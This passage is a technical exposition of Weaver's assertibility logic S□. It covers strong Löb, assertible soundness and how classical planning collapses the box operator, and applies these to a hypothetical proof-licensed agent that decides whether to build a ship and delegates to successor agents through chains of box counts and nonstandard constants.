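| 2 | ψ → □ψ | Capture |
| 3 | ψ → A | From 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(ψ → A) | Capture, from 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □A | Law for "if", from 4 |
| 6 | □A → A | Assumption |
| 7 | □ψ → A | From 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | From 1 and 7 |
| 9 | A | From 3 and 8 |
| 10 | (□A → A) → A | Conditional proof, from 6 to 9 |

Line 2 has no counterpart for Prov, because S□ does not prove ψ → Prov(ψ) in general. The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem therefore needs "if A is provable, then A" to be a theorem. Here we only need to assume Release for A, derive A, and discharge the assumption.

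The converse, A → (□A → A), is trivial, so Release for A is equivalent to A. Suppose that M has proved □A, where A is the statement that the ship will not explode, and its designers want to help it reach A. Release as a general axiom is inconsistent, so they consider adding only the instance □A → A. This amounts to adding A itself as an axiom. The corresponding axiom for Prov, provability in PA, is weaker. Adding Prov(⊥) → ⊥ to PA gives the consistent system PA + Con(PA), whereas adding □⊥ → ⊥ to S□ gives a contradiction.

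Applying Capture and the law for "if" to the result in line 10 gives a further equivalence:

□(□A → A) ↔ □A

A warrant for Release for A, which says that a warrant for A is reliable, is therefore already a warrant for A. By contrast, S□ proves □(Prov(A) → A) for every A, so it is assertible that a formal proof of A is reliable whether or not A itself is assertible.

The formula in line 10 is the strong Löb axiom of intuitionistic modal logic. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, derive it from Capture and the usual form of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. Adapting an argument by Dick de Jongh, they also prove the converse: given the basic laws for □, the strong axiom implies Capture. Accepting Capture and Löb's theorem is thus the same as accepting that Release for A always implies A. *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023) notes that the resulting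 logic is also the provability logic of an extension of Heyting arithmetic, for a special notion called slow provability, so the combination of principles has uses independent of Weaver's idea of a warrant.

The axiom is easier to understand as a form of induction, which is how *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (Litak, 2017) describes it. We say that a sentence holds at stage i if it is not in Fᵢ, where F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on are the sets from the proof of complete consistency. Then □A holds at stage 0 whatever A is, and it holds at each later stage if A held at the stage before. If Release for A holds at every stage, then A holds at stage 0 because □A does. So □A holds at stage 1, which means A does too, and so on through all the stages.

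### "Not not assertible"

Taking A to be ⊥ in the strong axiom gives (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is the same as

¬¬□⊥

S□ therefore refutes ¬□⊥, the statement that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Weaver derived this in 2011 from a variant of the liar, a sentence K equivalent to □¬K, "the negation of K is assertible":

1. Suppose K. Then □¬K. By Capture, □K. Together these give □⊥, so K → □⊥.
2. Suppose ¬K. By Capture, □¬K, which is equivalent to K. This is a contradiction, so ¬¬K.
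3. If □⊥ implied ⊥, the first step would give ¬K, which contradicts the second. So □⊥ → ⊥ is false.

He called K "weakly false", meaning that K implies □⊥. Ordinary falsity, K → ⊥, is stronger, and the paradox returns if we equate the two. In 2025 Weaver introduced the word "anomalous" for statements in a similar position. For example, if L is the assertible liar, □L is anomalous because we can refute ¬□L, yet □L would make every falsehood assertible. He admitted that this is "not a happy conclusion", though it is not a contradiction.

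On a classical reading, ¬¬□⊥ means there is a compelling argument for 0 = 1. Weaver reads it constructively as "we cannot rule out the possibility that ⊥ is assertible", and gives this as his reason for not adopting Release. In 2011 he explained more specifically that establishing ¬□⊥ would require a way to turn any hypothetical proof that a falsehood is provable into a proof of a falsehood. Having such a method would lead to a contradiction, and the method would be circular in the same way as Release.

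The longer explanation is better because "we cannot rule it out" suggests mere ignorance. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency in that sense, since it does not prove Con(PA). But if PA is sound, it does not refute Con(PA) either, so we can settle the question by adding Con(PA) as an axiom. S□ does refute ¬□⊥, so no consistent extension of S□ can prove ¬□⊥.

Weaver compared ¬¬□⊥ with the theorem of PA that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. The comparison is inexact because that theorem concerns a proof of consistency. Its counterpart for □ is the implication □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is half of the equivalence above for A = ⊥ and means that a warrant for "0 = 1 is not assertible" would yield a warrant for 0 = 1. The statement ¬¬□⊥ goes further, because it rejects ¬□⊥ itself and not just the possibility of a warrant for it.

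The stages show how ¬¬□⊥ can hold without □⊥ being a theorem. Every sentence counts as assertible at stage 0, so □⊥ holds there, but it fails at every other stage. In this interpretation, lower-numbered stages count as later, and a negation holds at a stage exactly when the negated sentence fails there and at all later stages. Stage 0 is later than every other stage, so ¬□⊥ fails everywhere and ¬¬□⊥ holds everywhere.

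According to Visser and Litak, every sentence built from ⊥ using □ and the logical connectives is equivalent either to a trivial truth or to ⊥ with zero or more boxes in front of it. They call ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on "degrees of falsity", and each implies the next. For example, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to ⊥, and Release for □⊥, which is □□⊥ → □⊥, is equivalent to □⊥.

S□ refutes ¬□A for every sentence A, not just for ⊥. Anything follows from ⊥, so □⊥ implies □A, and ¬¬□⊥ therefore implies ¬¬□A. So if S□ is consistent, it can never prove that a statement is not assertible. For example, even if M can prove that a ship will explode, it cannot prove that "the ship will not explode" is not assertible.

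### What □A means for an arithmetical statement

For an arithmetical A we can say exactly how much weaker □A is than A. The derivation applies to any sentence A for which S□ proves "A or not A", and its conclusion is

□A ↔ (A ∨ □⊥)

From left to right, suppose □A, and consider the two cases that excluded middle provides:

- If A holds, then so does "A or □⊥".
- If ¬A holds, Capture gives □¬A, which is □(A → ⊥). The law for "if" turns this into □A → □⊥, and since we have □A, we get □⊥.

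From right to left, A implies □A by Capture. □⊥ implies □A because A follows from ⊥. This direction does not need excluded middle.

We can now restate assertible soundness without a box in front of A. For every arithmetical sentence A, S□ proves

Prov(A) → (A ∨ □⊥)

If A is provable, then either A holds or 0 = 1 is assertible. The soundness schema omits the second alternative: if A is provable, then A holds. Sentences that contain □ may not have such a restatement, because the left-to-right argument requires excluded middle.

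Assertible consistency, □Con(S□), becomes Con(S□) ∨ □⊥: either S□ is consistent, or 0 = 1 is assertible. Because Con(S□) is arithmetical, this is equivalent to

Prov(⊥) → □⊥

□Con(S□) is assertible soundness applied to ⊥, not a separate result with its own proof. It amounts to the claim that if S□ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is assertible.

Extra boxes weaken the conclusion further. Suppose A is arithmetical and □□A holds. Then either A or ¬A holds, and if ¬A holds, two uses of Capture give □□¬A, which together with □□A yields □□⊥. So □□A is equivalent to A ∨ □□⊥, and in general □ᵏA is equivalent to A ∨ □ᵏ⊥, where □ᵏ stands for k boxes. Each further box makes the second alternative easier to satisfy, and the box rule permits M to act on any of these statements.

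### What M knows about the ship

In each of the four situations from the previous section, M ended with □A, where A is the statement that the ship will not explode. By the equivalence, M has proved that either the ship will not explode or 0 = 1 is assertible. If 0 = 1 is assertible, then every sentence is, including "the ship will explode", so assertibility does not indicate which ships are safe.

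In the example of the ship with the bomb, the computer detonates the bomb only if it reaches a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. If that happens, S□ also proves 0 = 1, so by assertible soundness 0 = 1 is assertible. M can therefore show that if the bomb goes off, M's own reasoning has led to 0 = 1, but it cannot show that the bomb will not go off. This seems to be the right conclusion for M, and a person who decided to board the ship would probably reason the same way.

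A person would then add that 0 = 1 is obviously not assertible and infer that the ship is safe. M cannot take this last step. If the designers enabled it to do so by adding the axiom ¬□⊥, M would have both ¬□⊥ and ¬¬□⊥. Its system would be inconsistent, so it would prove every licence and could build any ship, including the one whose engine is bound to overheat.

### The designer's trust and the agent's

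The designers can nevertheless treat M's proof of □A in S□ as showing that A is true, if they accept that S is sound. By the theorem on complete consistency, if S is sound, S□ proves no false arithmetical sentence, with or without boxes in front of it. So if M has proved □A, A is not false, and since A is arithmetical, it is true.

To reach this conclusion, the designers need resources that M lacks. The first set in the proof, F₀, contains all the false arithmetical sentences, so the designers must be able to talk about truth for the whole language of arithmetic. They reason in a stronger theory, just as a logician does when using a truth predicate to prove PA sound.

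Their guarantee for a particular arithmetical statement A is the implication

Prov(□A) → A

M cannot prove this in general. For A = ⊥, it is the statement that S□ does not prove □⊥, which implies that S□ is consistent. If S□ is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove its own consistency.

M can, however, prove □□G, where G is the guarantee. G is an arithmetical sentence, because Prov(□A) is a statement about numbers even though □A is not. If G fails, then S□ proves □A although A is false. Assertible soundness then gives □□A, and applying Capture twice to ¬A gives □□¬A, so □□⊥ follows. Hence S□ proves G ∨ □□⊥, which is equivalent to □□G.

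One box would be too strong, because for A = ⊥, □G is equivalent to Prov(□⊥) → □⊥. If S□ proved this, it would also prove □⊥ by Löb's theorem for Prov, but S□ does not prove □⊥ when S is sound. Since the box rule accepts any number of boxes, M may still perform any action that G licenses, relying on the designers' guarantee without being able to derive it.

The designers could also add the guarantee to M's axioms, for every arithmetical A. If S is sound, these axioms are true arithmetical sentences, so the enlarged base theory is sound too. M could then infer A whenever it learned that the original S□ proves □A, including when M had already proved □A there itself. But M would then reason in a larger system, and the guarantee would not cover proofs that use the added axioms.

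The designers therefore believe ¬Prov(□⊥), meaning that S□ never proves 0 = 1 to be assertible. This differs from ¬□⊥, which means that 0 = 1 is not assertible. If the designers accept the laws for □, they also cannot consistently believe ¬□⊥, but unlike M, they can reason about S□ from outside and prove something about what it derives.

### Does S□ verify its own soundness?

Weaver claims in the abstract of the 2013 paper that any arithmetically sound system of this kind "effectively verifies its own soundness". Several points support this claim. S□ proves one general statement about all its own theorems, including those that involve □ and those that depend on assertible soundness itself. PA has no counterpart to this for truth. The proof also has the usual form of a soundness proof. And if assertibility is the constructive notion of truth, as Weaver holds, then soundness means that every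 theorem is assertible.

A defender could add that the alternative □⊥ does no harm. Anyone who acts on a proof assumes that compelling arguments do not lead to falsehoods, and if 0 = 1 were assertible, no other method of proof would be any safer. On this view, S□ states a condition that ordinary reasoners leave unstated. Weaver also stressed to Muehlhauser that, in practice, an agent that can reason about assertibility can do everything it intuitively ought to be allowed to do.

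The case against saying that S□ proves soundness begins with the paper's own definition, which characterises the soundness of S by the schema Prov(A) → A. For arithmetical statements, S□ proves only Prov(A) → (A ∨ □⊥). Reading truth as assertibility does not quite remove the difference, because arithmetic in S□ is classical and both A and □A are meaningful there. S□ can therefore express ordinary soundness for each arithmetical statement, but it does not prove it in general.

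A more serious objection is that assertible soundness is easy to obtain if we do not care what else the system proves. If we add to PA a predicate □ and the single axiom that every sentence is assertible, the new system proves in one step that all its theorems are assertible, and it proves no new arithmetical sentences. But it also proves □⊥, so the box rule would license every action. S□ built on the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) has the same defect. It verifies its own soundness in Weaver's sense, but it also proves that every sentence is assertible.

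S□ built on a sound theory is much better than either of these, because it never proves □⊥. This makes M's licences trustworthy, but S□ cannot prove that it never proves □⊥. S□ verifies the same things about itself in the good case and the bad ones, and only the designers can tell these cases apart.

"Assertible soundness" is therefore a more accurate name for the result, and Weaver now describes arithmetic with an assertibility predicate as "assertibly sound" and "assertibly consistent". Saying that the system verifies its own soundness is defensible for a reader who identifies truth with assertibility. But most readers will take this to mean that M can prove its arithmetical conclusions true, whereas M can prove only that either they are true or 0 = 1 is assertible.

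## Does the agent's self-trust survive classical reasoning about actions?

M's trust in its own proofs survives classical reasoning about physical events and about which proofs exist, but not classical reasoning about assertibility. These are easy to confuse in planning. M can safely assume that it either builds the ship or does not. But if "licensed" means that the ship's safety is assertible, then assuming that building is either licensed or not lets M conclude that it may build, whatever the ship is like.

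Excluded middle for □L, where L is the assertible liar, makes 0 = 1 assertible. The same is true of excluded middle for □A whatever A is, even if A is a plain statement about a ship. This is so even though Weaver attributes the danger to proofs whose validity depends on one another.

Weaver did not discuss what this means for an agent that plans its actions, and nobody else seems to have published on it. The results about planning in this section are therefore new derivations from the axioms of S□, and other logicians have not checked them.

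### What one case split proves

For any sentence A, S□ proves

(□A ∨ ¬□A) → □A

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬□A | Assumption |
| 2 | □A → A | From 1, since anything follows from a contradiction |
| 3 | A | From 2, by the strong Löb axiom (□A → A) → A |
| 4 | □A | Capture, from 3 |
| 5 | ¬□A → □A | Conditional proof, from 1 to 4 |
| 6 | (□A ∨ ¬□A) → □A | From 5, since □A also implies itself |

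A does not have to refer to itself or to any proof. The self-reference is in the derivation of the strong Löb axiom, which uses a sentence ψ constructed from A.

Conversely, □A trivially implies "□A or not □A", so excluded middle for □A is equivalent to □A. M can therefore prove that A is either assertible or not assertible only if it can prove that A is assertible.

If M's logic is classical throughout, M can prove □A for every A, and the box rule then permits every action. The classical version of S□ is still consistent if S is, because the model in which everything is assertible satisfies excluded middle for all sentences. Visser and Litak describe the same collapse in modal logic, where adding classical logic to the strong Löb axiom turns □ into the *verum* operator, making every statement that begins with □ equivalent to a trivial truth.

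The same model shows that classical S□ proves no new arithmetical sentences. Designers who tested M for contradictions or false theorems about numbers would find none, even though M had permission to do anything.

The Release rule shows how M's self-trust fails under classical reasoning. The rule lets M infer A once it has proved □A, so excluded middle for □A is as strong as A. M could prove Goldbach's conjecture by assuming that the conjecture is either assertible or not. The same reasoning applied to 0 = 1 gives a contradiction.

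### A planner decides whether to build

In the earlier example, the ship with the overheating engine is safe only if PA is inconsistent. Let A be the false statement that the ship will not explode. To prepare for either outcome, M's planning software starts from the premise that building the ship is either licensed or not licensed. M will build the ship if building is licensed and order a new engine if it is not.

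Suppose the software writes "building is licensed" as □A. M can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □A. Then M has its licence.
2. Suppose ¬□A. By lines 1 to 4 of the table, □A follows, so M has its licence in this case too.
3. Since one of the two cases holds, □A.

The planner may have wanted only a list of contingencies. But M searches for proofs of its licences, and the proof of this one is short. The box rule then permits M to build the ship, even though the ship will certainly explode.

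The problem also extends to other actions. S□ proves that its own consistency is assertible, and therefore that the consistency of PA is too. Since A is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", □A and □Con(PA) together give □⊥, which licenses every other action.

A very similar case split is harmless. Since A is arithmetical, S□ proves □A ∨ □¬A. M can divide its problem into those two cases, but the second does not lead to □A, so M gets no licence. The trouble comes from replacing the second case, "the ship's failure is assertible", with "the ship's safety is not assertible", a statement that S□ refutes.

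□A is a poor translation of "building is licensed". M's instructions permit it to build once it has *found a proof* of A or □A, and whether it has found one is a fact about M's memory. The planner should therefore ask whether M will find a proof of □A by noon. If M finds one, the box rule permits it to build. If it doesn't, M orders the engine and has learned nothing about A. This is an ordinary classical case split, and M can check its records at noon to see which case holds.

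### Which assumptions are safe?

The proof of complete consistency uses sets F₀, F₁, F₂, …, which contain the sentences counted as false at each stage. We can test an assumption against these sets. If it is in none of them, we can add it to S□ as an axiom and the proof still works, so M will not obtain a licence for a false arithmetical statement.

To describe actions, Weaver adds symbols for events in the last part of his 2013 paper, including one for "the agent performs the nth action", and assumes that his theorems still hold. We can check this assumption for the theorem on complete consistency. Let Build be the statement that M builds the ship. We put Build in every set if M never builds the ship, and in none of them if it does. Every sentence without □ is then in all the sets if it is false and in none if it is true, just as in arithmetic. The proof of complete consistency therefore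 still works if all the axioms of S are true, including those about the physical world.

The table shows how several assumptions fare when A is arithmetical.

| Assumption | When it is counted as false | What M can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Build ∨ ¬Build | Never | Nothing about □A |
| Prov(□A) ∨ ¬Prov(□A) | Never | □□A, but only in the first case |
| Build → □A | If M builds and A is false | □A, if M learns that it will build |
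| □A → Build | If M does not build | Build |
| Build ↔ □A | Unless M builds and A is true | Build and □A |
| □A ∨ ¬□A | If A is false | □A |

Applying excluded middle to Build is safe because the description of the event does not use □. The case split on the Riemann hypothesis that Weaver described to Muehlhauser is also safe, because the hypothesis is a statement of arithmetic and so does not use □.

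If Capture applies to Build, excluded middle gives the odd result □Build ∨ □¬Build. Before M decides whether to build the ship, there is already a compelling argument that it will or a compelling argument that it will not. This causes no technical problem, but Weaver's defence of Capture concerns mathematical statements, and it is unclear what such an argument about a future decision would be. The designers could exempt statements about actions from Capture and still have assertible soundness, because its proof uses Capture only for the jump axiom. However, Weaver's argument about successor agents uses Capture for statements about actions.

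Excluded middle is also safe for Prov(□A), which is arithmetical. If Prov(□A) holds, assertible soundness gives □□A, which is a licence. If Prov(□A) fails, M can infer that S□ is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, but it cannot infer ¬□A, and the derivation of the licence cannot start without it.

### Rules that connect assertibility with action

The designers may also want M to know how it decides what to do. The rule Build → □A, "M builds only if A is assertible", is safe as long as it is true, which here means that M does not build the ship if A is false.

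The designers' rule, Build → □A, is classically equivalent to ¬□A → ¬Build, "if A is not assertible, M does not build". But in S□ the second version is already a theorem, because S□ refutes ¬□A and anything follows from a contradiction. For the same reason, S□ proves ¬(Build ∧ ¬□A), "M never builds when A is not assertible". Both would be theorems even if M built every ship it could, so designers who wrote the rule in either of the last two forms would learn nothing about M from a proof of it.

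The reverse rule, □A → Build, says that M builds whenever A is assertible. It looks like a reasonable description of an agent that acts on its licences, but it lets M prove that it will build:

1. Suppose ¬Build. By the rule, ¬□A.
2. S□ refutes ¬□A, so ¬¬Build.
3. By excluded middle for Build, Build.

The argument uses excluded middle only for a physical event. It works equally well for any statement C that obeys excluded middle, so for every such C, S□ proves

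(□A → C) ↔ C

A statement about numbers or physical events therefore follows from □A only if it holds anyway. M cannot use assertibility to predict anything about the world, including its own behaviour.

The sets F give the same result. F₀ contains no sentence of the form □A, because every sentence counts as assertible at that stage. An agent that acted on everything assertible would then have to perform every action, so the rule □A → Build stays out of F₀ only if M builds the ship.

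M proves Build from one half of the two-way rule Build ↔ □A, and then □A from the other half, so the rule gives M both a prediction that it will build and a licence to do so. If A is false, the rule is counted as false whatever M does. If A is true but M has no proof of it, a cautious M would not build, so the rule is again counted as false. In both cases, M would still prove that it builds.

With more than one action, these rules can lead to a contradiction. Suppose M can build the ship or scrap the hull, but not both, and suppose its axioms say that it performs each action whenever the corresponding licence is assertible. M then proves that it will do both.

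Giving up excluded middle for actions would not solve this problem. Steps 1 and 2 above do not use excluded middle, so M would still prove ¬¬Build. If M then observed that it had not built the ship and added ¬Build to its premises, its system would be inconsistent.

The corresponding two-way rule for proofs, Build ↔ Prov(□A), has none of these defects. It contains no □ outside Prov, so if it correctly describes what M does, it is in none of the sets. M can adopt it and use classical logic for both sides.

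### When the licence mentions the action

So far, A has been a statement about the ship's design, which does not depend on whether M builds it. Licences often have a different form. In Weaver's model, an agent may act only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. The corresponding licence for the ship is

A = (Build → Safe)

where Safe means that the ship does not explode. This statement is automatically true if M does not build the ship.

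Suppose M's axioms include the rule Build → Prov(A), which says that M builds only if A is provable. The rule contains no □, and its direction is the safe one. But M can reason as follows:

1. Suppose Build. Then Prov(A) by the rule, and □A by assertible soundness.
2. Suppose ¬Build. Then A is true because its premise is false, and Capture gives □A.
3. By excluded middle for Build, □A.

By the box rule, M may now build the ship, although it has used no information about the ship at all.

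The rule misdescribes M. According to it, M builds only if A is provable, but the box rule also lets M build on a proof of □A. If M does so when A is not provable, one of its axioms is false. S is then unsound, and complete consistency no longer protects M.

Weaver's condition for action has a similar form, with some number of boxes in front of the goal. He notes that it does not respect the box rule. The argument above suggests that this matters, because an agent that knew that it satisfied his condition and also followed the box rule would have a licence for every action.

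The remedy is to describe all the licences that M accepts. Let □ᵏA stand for A with k boxes in front of it. The correct rule is that M builds only if, for some k, S□ proves □ᵏA. Repeating the argument now gives

∃k □ᵏA

and this is not a licence, because the box rule requires M to prove □ᵏA for a particular k. The designers must not be tempted to accept it as one. Even when A is false, ∃k □ᵏA is not in any of the sets, because each set Fᵢ leaves out □ᵏA for every k greater than i.

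With the corrected rule, M's self-knowledge is safe. The rule is true if the control program starts construction only after M proves □ᵏA for some k. If the other axioms of S are also true, complete consistency implies that M cannot prove □ᵏA when A is false. So if M builds the ship, A is true and the ship does not explode.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to describe M's actions in terms of the proofs it has found, never □. Weaver's model already does this, since its condition for action refers to provability. M can then use classical logic to plan around its own searches, as in the noon deadline example.

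The drawback is that M needs a more detailed description of itself. "M does whatever is assertible" is short and does not depend on M's hardware, but M cannot adopt it. M's description has to refer to particular searches, with their time limits, and to every form of licence M accepts. The time limits matter because M can check that a search has not succeeded by noon, but if S□ is consistent, M can never prove that an *unlimited* search for □A will fail. Such a proof would also show that S□ is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

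Another remedy is to restrict excluded middle to what Weaver calls *definite* conditions. In *Truth and meaningfulness* he applies this idea to definitions by cases. Suppose a relation is meaningful only for objects that satisfy some condition, and we want to extend it by making it false for all other objects. This works only if every object definitely does or does not satisfy the condition. Otherwise, we may not know which case applies.

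The same point applies to a plan such as "build if A is assertible, and otherwise scrap the hull". Unless □A is definite, the plan does not specify what M should do, so M should reject it as incomplete. This remedy works only if the designers apply the restriction to M's decision rules as well as to its logic. Restricting excluded middle alone would stop the planner's case split but would not stop M from deriving Build from □A → Build.

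The restriction rules out most uses of □ in a plan. M can prove that □A is definite only when it can already prove □A. Other conditions that contain □ are rarely definite either. Among Visser and Litak's degrees of falsity (⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on), only ⊥ is definite, unless the system proves that some falsehood is assertible. In practice, the designers could allow excluded middle for every sentence that does not contain □. A program can check this, and statements about provability qualify because □ occurs in them only as part of a coded sentence.

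Inserting double negations is a standard way to reproduce classical arguments in intuitionistic logic. M could then reason about □A as if it obeyed excluded middle, but would conclude ¬¬□A instead of □A. Visser and Litak note that such translations work for their logic, but only because statements about □ become trivial. S□ proves ¬¬□A for every A, so this conclusion would not help M choose between ships, and the designers could not safely accept it as a licence.

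The designers could instead keep classical planning outside S□. A separate planner would reason classically in a language without □ and treat M's theorem prover as an instrument that sometimes reports a proof of □A. If the designers are confident that S is sound, they can give the planner a guarantee that, for arithmetical A, a proof of □A in S□ means that A is true. The planner can then conclude that the ship is safe, which M cannot do, and use this in a classical plan.

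This arrangement is probably the most convenient for an engineer, because existing planning software could remain unchanged. But assertible soundness now covers only the theorem prover, while the planner, which makes the decisions, reasons in a classical theory that cannot prove its own soundness. If the planner learns that an earlier run of its own program proved that a launch was safe, it faces the original Löbian obstacle and must check the proof. Adding □ and its laws to the planner's classical theory would bring back the collapse.

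## Can the agent hand its task to a successor that reasons as it does?

M can hand its task to a successor that reasons in the same system, as long as the successor acts on slightly stricter licences than M does. This allows chains of successors of any finite length. Weaver also proposed an infinite chain in which all the agents are equally capable, but the system they use proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so it licenses every action.

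### Why delegating an action is harder

When an assistant reports a proof of A, M has to judge one statement, from which it gets □A by assertible soundness. To hand a successor the power to act, M must endorse in advance every judgement the successor may make about which actions are licensed, because M does not yet know what the successor will prove or do. M faces the same problem if it rewrites its own program, since the rewritten program is a successor too.

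Demski and colleagues take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff what they call the Vingean principle, that a theory of trust must allow for agents that cannot predict what their successors will do. If M could predict every action its successor would take, it could check each one itself and would have little need for a successor.

Weaver's simplest solution is to have the successor only prove theorems, while M decides what to do with them. The problem then becomes that of the assistant's report. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. The drawback is that M must perform every action itself and can never improve the part of its program that acts.

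Now suppose that the successor may act. Call the first agent M₁ and its successor M₂, and let G be the statement that their goal is achieved. M₂ takes an action only after proving that the action leads to G, and M₁ can establish this by examining M₂'s program. If M₂ acts, S□ proves that its action leads to G, so by assertible soundness this is assertible. M₁ can therefore conclude that G is assertible (□G), but not G itself.

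The box rule would let M₁ accept the extra box, since it allows any number of boxes. But a successor that follows the same rule may act on a proof of G with any number of boxes in front. M₁ can then conclude only that G holds with *some* number of boxes, which, as before, does not permit it to act. Giving both agents the same fixed limit also fails. If M₂ accepts up to k boxes, M₁ can conclude only that G holds with k + 1 boxes, one more than its own limit allows.

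### Counting down the boxes

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver solved this by giving the successor a lower limit. Let B be the statement that the ship will not explode, and suppose M₁ may build the ship once it has proved □⁹B, which is B with nine boxes in front. M₁ creates a successor that must prove □⁸B, and reasons as follows:

1. If the successor builds the ship, it has proved □⁸B, so Prov(□⁸B).
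2. By assertible soundness, □□⁸B, which is □⁹B.

So whenever the successor builds a ship, M₁ can draw a conclusion that would have led it to build the ship itself. It does not need to know which ship the successor will choose or how it will prove □⁸B. The successor can in turn create an agent that accepts seven boxes, and so on. After nine such steps, the last agent must prove B without any boxes. It can still build ships, but it cannot use this argument to endorse another agent, because if its successor proved B, it could conclude only □B.

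By Capture, □⁸B implies □⁹B, so a limit of eight boxes is stricter than a limit of nine, and later agents can do less. For example, let C be the statement that S□ never proves □⊥. As shown earlier, S□ proves □□C, but if S is sound, S□ does not prove □C. An agent that accepts two boxes may therefore perform an action licensed by C, while its successor, which accepts only one, may not.

If S is sound, however, the designers can trust the nine-box agent as much as the stricter one that must prove B itself, because complete consistency covers any number of boxes. They could start with a billion boxes, and the chain would be longer than any real series of machines. Only a theorist who wants the chain to go on forever without losing strength from one agent to the next needs something more.

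### The constants κ

To get an infinite chain, Weaver replaces the numbers 9, 8, 7, … with constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, which he adds to the language of S. For each i there is an axiom

κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1

We call the resulting theory S\*, and we write S\*□ for S\* with □ and its axioms added. From here on, Prov means provability in S\*□.

No ordinary numbers (0, 1, 2, …) satisfy all the new axioms. They imply κ₁ = κ₂ + 1 = κ₃ + 2 and so on, so κ₁ would have to be at least as large as every ordinary number. But ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms. For the first three, we can let κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and κ₄ be 3, 2, 1 and 0. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a proof of a contradiction in S\* would already be a proof from S and a finite set of the new axioms. Hence S\* is consistent if S is. Its models are *nonstandard*, which means that they contain extra "numbers" larger than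 every ordinary number.

We write □[κ]G for G with κ boxes in front. S\*□ can express this even though κ has no definite value, because □ applies to codes and a simple function turns a number k into the code of G with k boxes in front. Let Actᵢ(n) be the statement that agent Mᵢ takes the nth action. The licence that Mᵢ needs for this action is a proof of

Actᵢ(n) → □[κᵢ]G

All the agents reason in S\*□, and only the constant in their licences differs.

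Suppose that action n₀ is the activation of M₂. M₁ needs two premises about its successor:

- *M₂ acts only on a proof.* For every n, Act₂(n) → Prov(Act₂(n) → □[κ₂]G).
- *M₂ will do something.* Act₁(n₀) → ∃n Act₂(n).

The second premise rules out a successor that never acts, which would satisfy the first premise trivially. Weaver suggests that the second premise may be easy to prove if a slow but certain way to achieve G is available and M₂'s job is to look for a faster one. Alternatively, the designers could count an exhaustive search that finds no way to achieve G as an acceptable outcome.

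M₁ can now derive its licence to activate M₂. The derivation below is slightly shorter than Weaver's, which also uses the law for "there is".

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act₁(n₀) | Assumption |
| 2 | Act₂(n), for some n | M₂ will do something |
| 3 | Prov(Act₂(n) → □[κ₂]G) | M₂ acts only on a proof |
| 4 | □(Act₂(n) → □[κ₂]G) | Assertible soundness, from 3 |
| 5 | □Act₂(n) | Capture, from 2 |
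| 6 | □□[κ₂]G | Law for "if", from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □[κ₁]G | From 6, since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1 |
| 8 | Act₁(n₀) → □[κ₁]G | Conditional proof, from 1 to 7 |

Line 5 is the step that needs Capture for statements about actions. Without Capture, M₁ could conclude that "if M₂ takes the action, the goal follows" is assertible, but not that the goal itself is assertible.

M₂ can license M₃ in the same way, using κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and the chain can continue forever. The agents are all equally strong, although the licences seem to get stricter along the chain, as they did with nine boxes and eight. Any constraint the axioms place on the size of κᵢ also applies to the next constant. If we replace each constant in a proof with the next one in the list, the axioms therefore remain axioms, and a proof about κ₁ becomes a proof about κ₂. Replacing κ₁ with κ₁ + 1 and each later constant with the one before it turns a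 proof about κ₂ into a proof about κ₁.

If M₂ followed the box rule and also accepted its licence with an extra box in front, line 7 would have one box too many. Weaver mentions that transfinite numbers of boxes could allow for this, but he does not develop the idea.

### What the constants make assertible

Weaver assumes that his theorems on assertible soundness and complete consistency also hold for S\*□. The proof of assertible soundness does carry over. But complete consistency requires a sound base theory, and S\* is not true of the ordinary numbers. In fact, S\*□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible:

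1. For each number m, S\* proves κ₁ ≥ m by using the first m of the new axioms. S\*□ can verify this, so it proves ∀m Prov(κ₁ ≥ m).
2. By assertible soundness, ∀m □(κ₁ ≥ m).
3. By the law for "all", □∀m(κ₁ ≥ m).
4. But S\*□ refutes ∀m(κ₁ ≥ m), since κ₁ + 1 is larger than κ₁. By Capture, this refutation is assertible, and the law for "if" then gives □⊥.

This makes every sentence assertible in S\*□, including G preceded by any positive number of boxes. S\*□ therefore proves □[κ₁]G for any goal G, so M₁ has a licence for every action, whether or not it has a successor. The system is still consistent if S is, by the same argument as for S□.

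Weaver does not mention this derivation, and other logicians have not checked it, but it uses only his axioms and the version of assertible soundness he assumes. If the derivation is correct, the infinite chain does not work as he described it. The finite chain is unaffected, because its limits are ordinary numbers and it needs no new axioms.

Dropping the step from ∀m □A(m) to □∀m A(m) might repair the infinite chain. The derivation of M₁'s licence does not use that step directly, and a small change to the axioms would preserve assertible soundness without it. But M₁ could then no longer build the ship whose safety it has proved only separately for each second of the flight. The designers would also need a new proof that the weakened system does not make 0 = 1 assertible in some other way.

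### The procrastination problem

An infinite chain could fail to achieve anything even if its licences are trustworthy. Suppose the goal is to launch the ship on any day. Each day, the current agent can launch the ship or activate a successor for the next day. Activating a successor counts as an action, so both of M₁'s premises about M₂ can be true when M₂ merely activates M₃. If every agent delegates, every agent has a licence, but the ship never launches. In the finite chain, the number of boxes acts as a deadline because the last agent can't delegate in this way.

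In 2013 Weaver suspected that the problem of delegated action had only nonstandard solutions. By the time he spoke to Muehlhauser, he could cite a theorem that made this precise. If T₀, T₁, T₂, … is an infinite sequence of theories that extend PA, and each proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) credits the theorem to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong.

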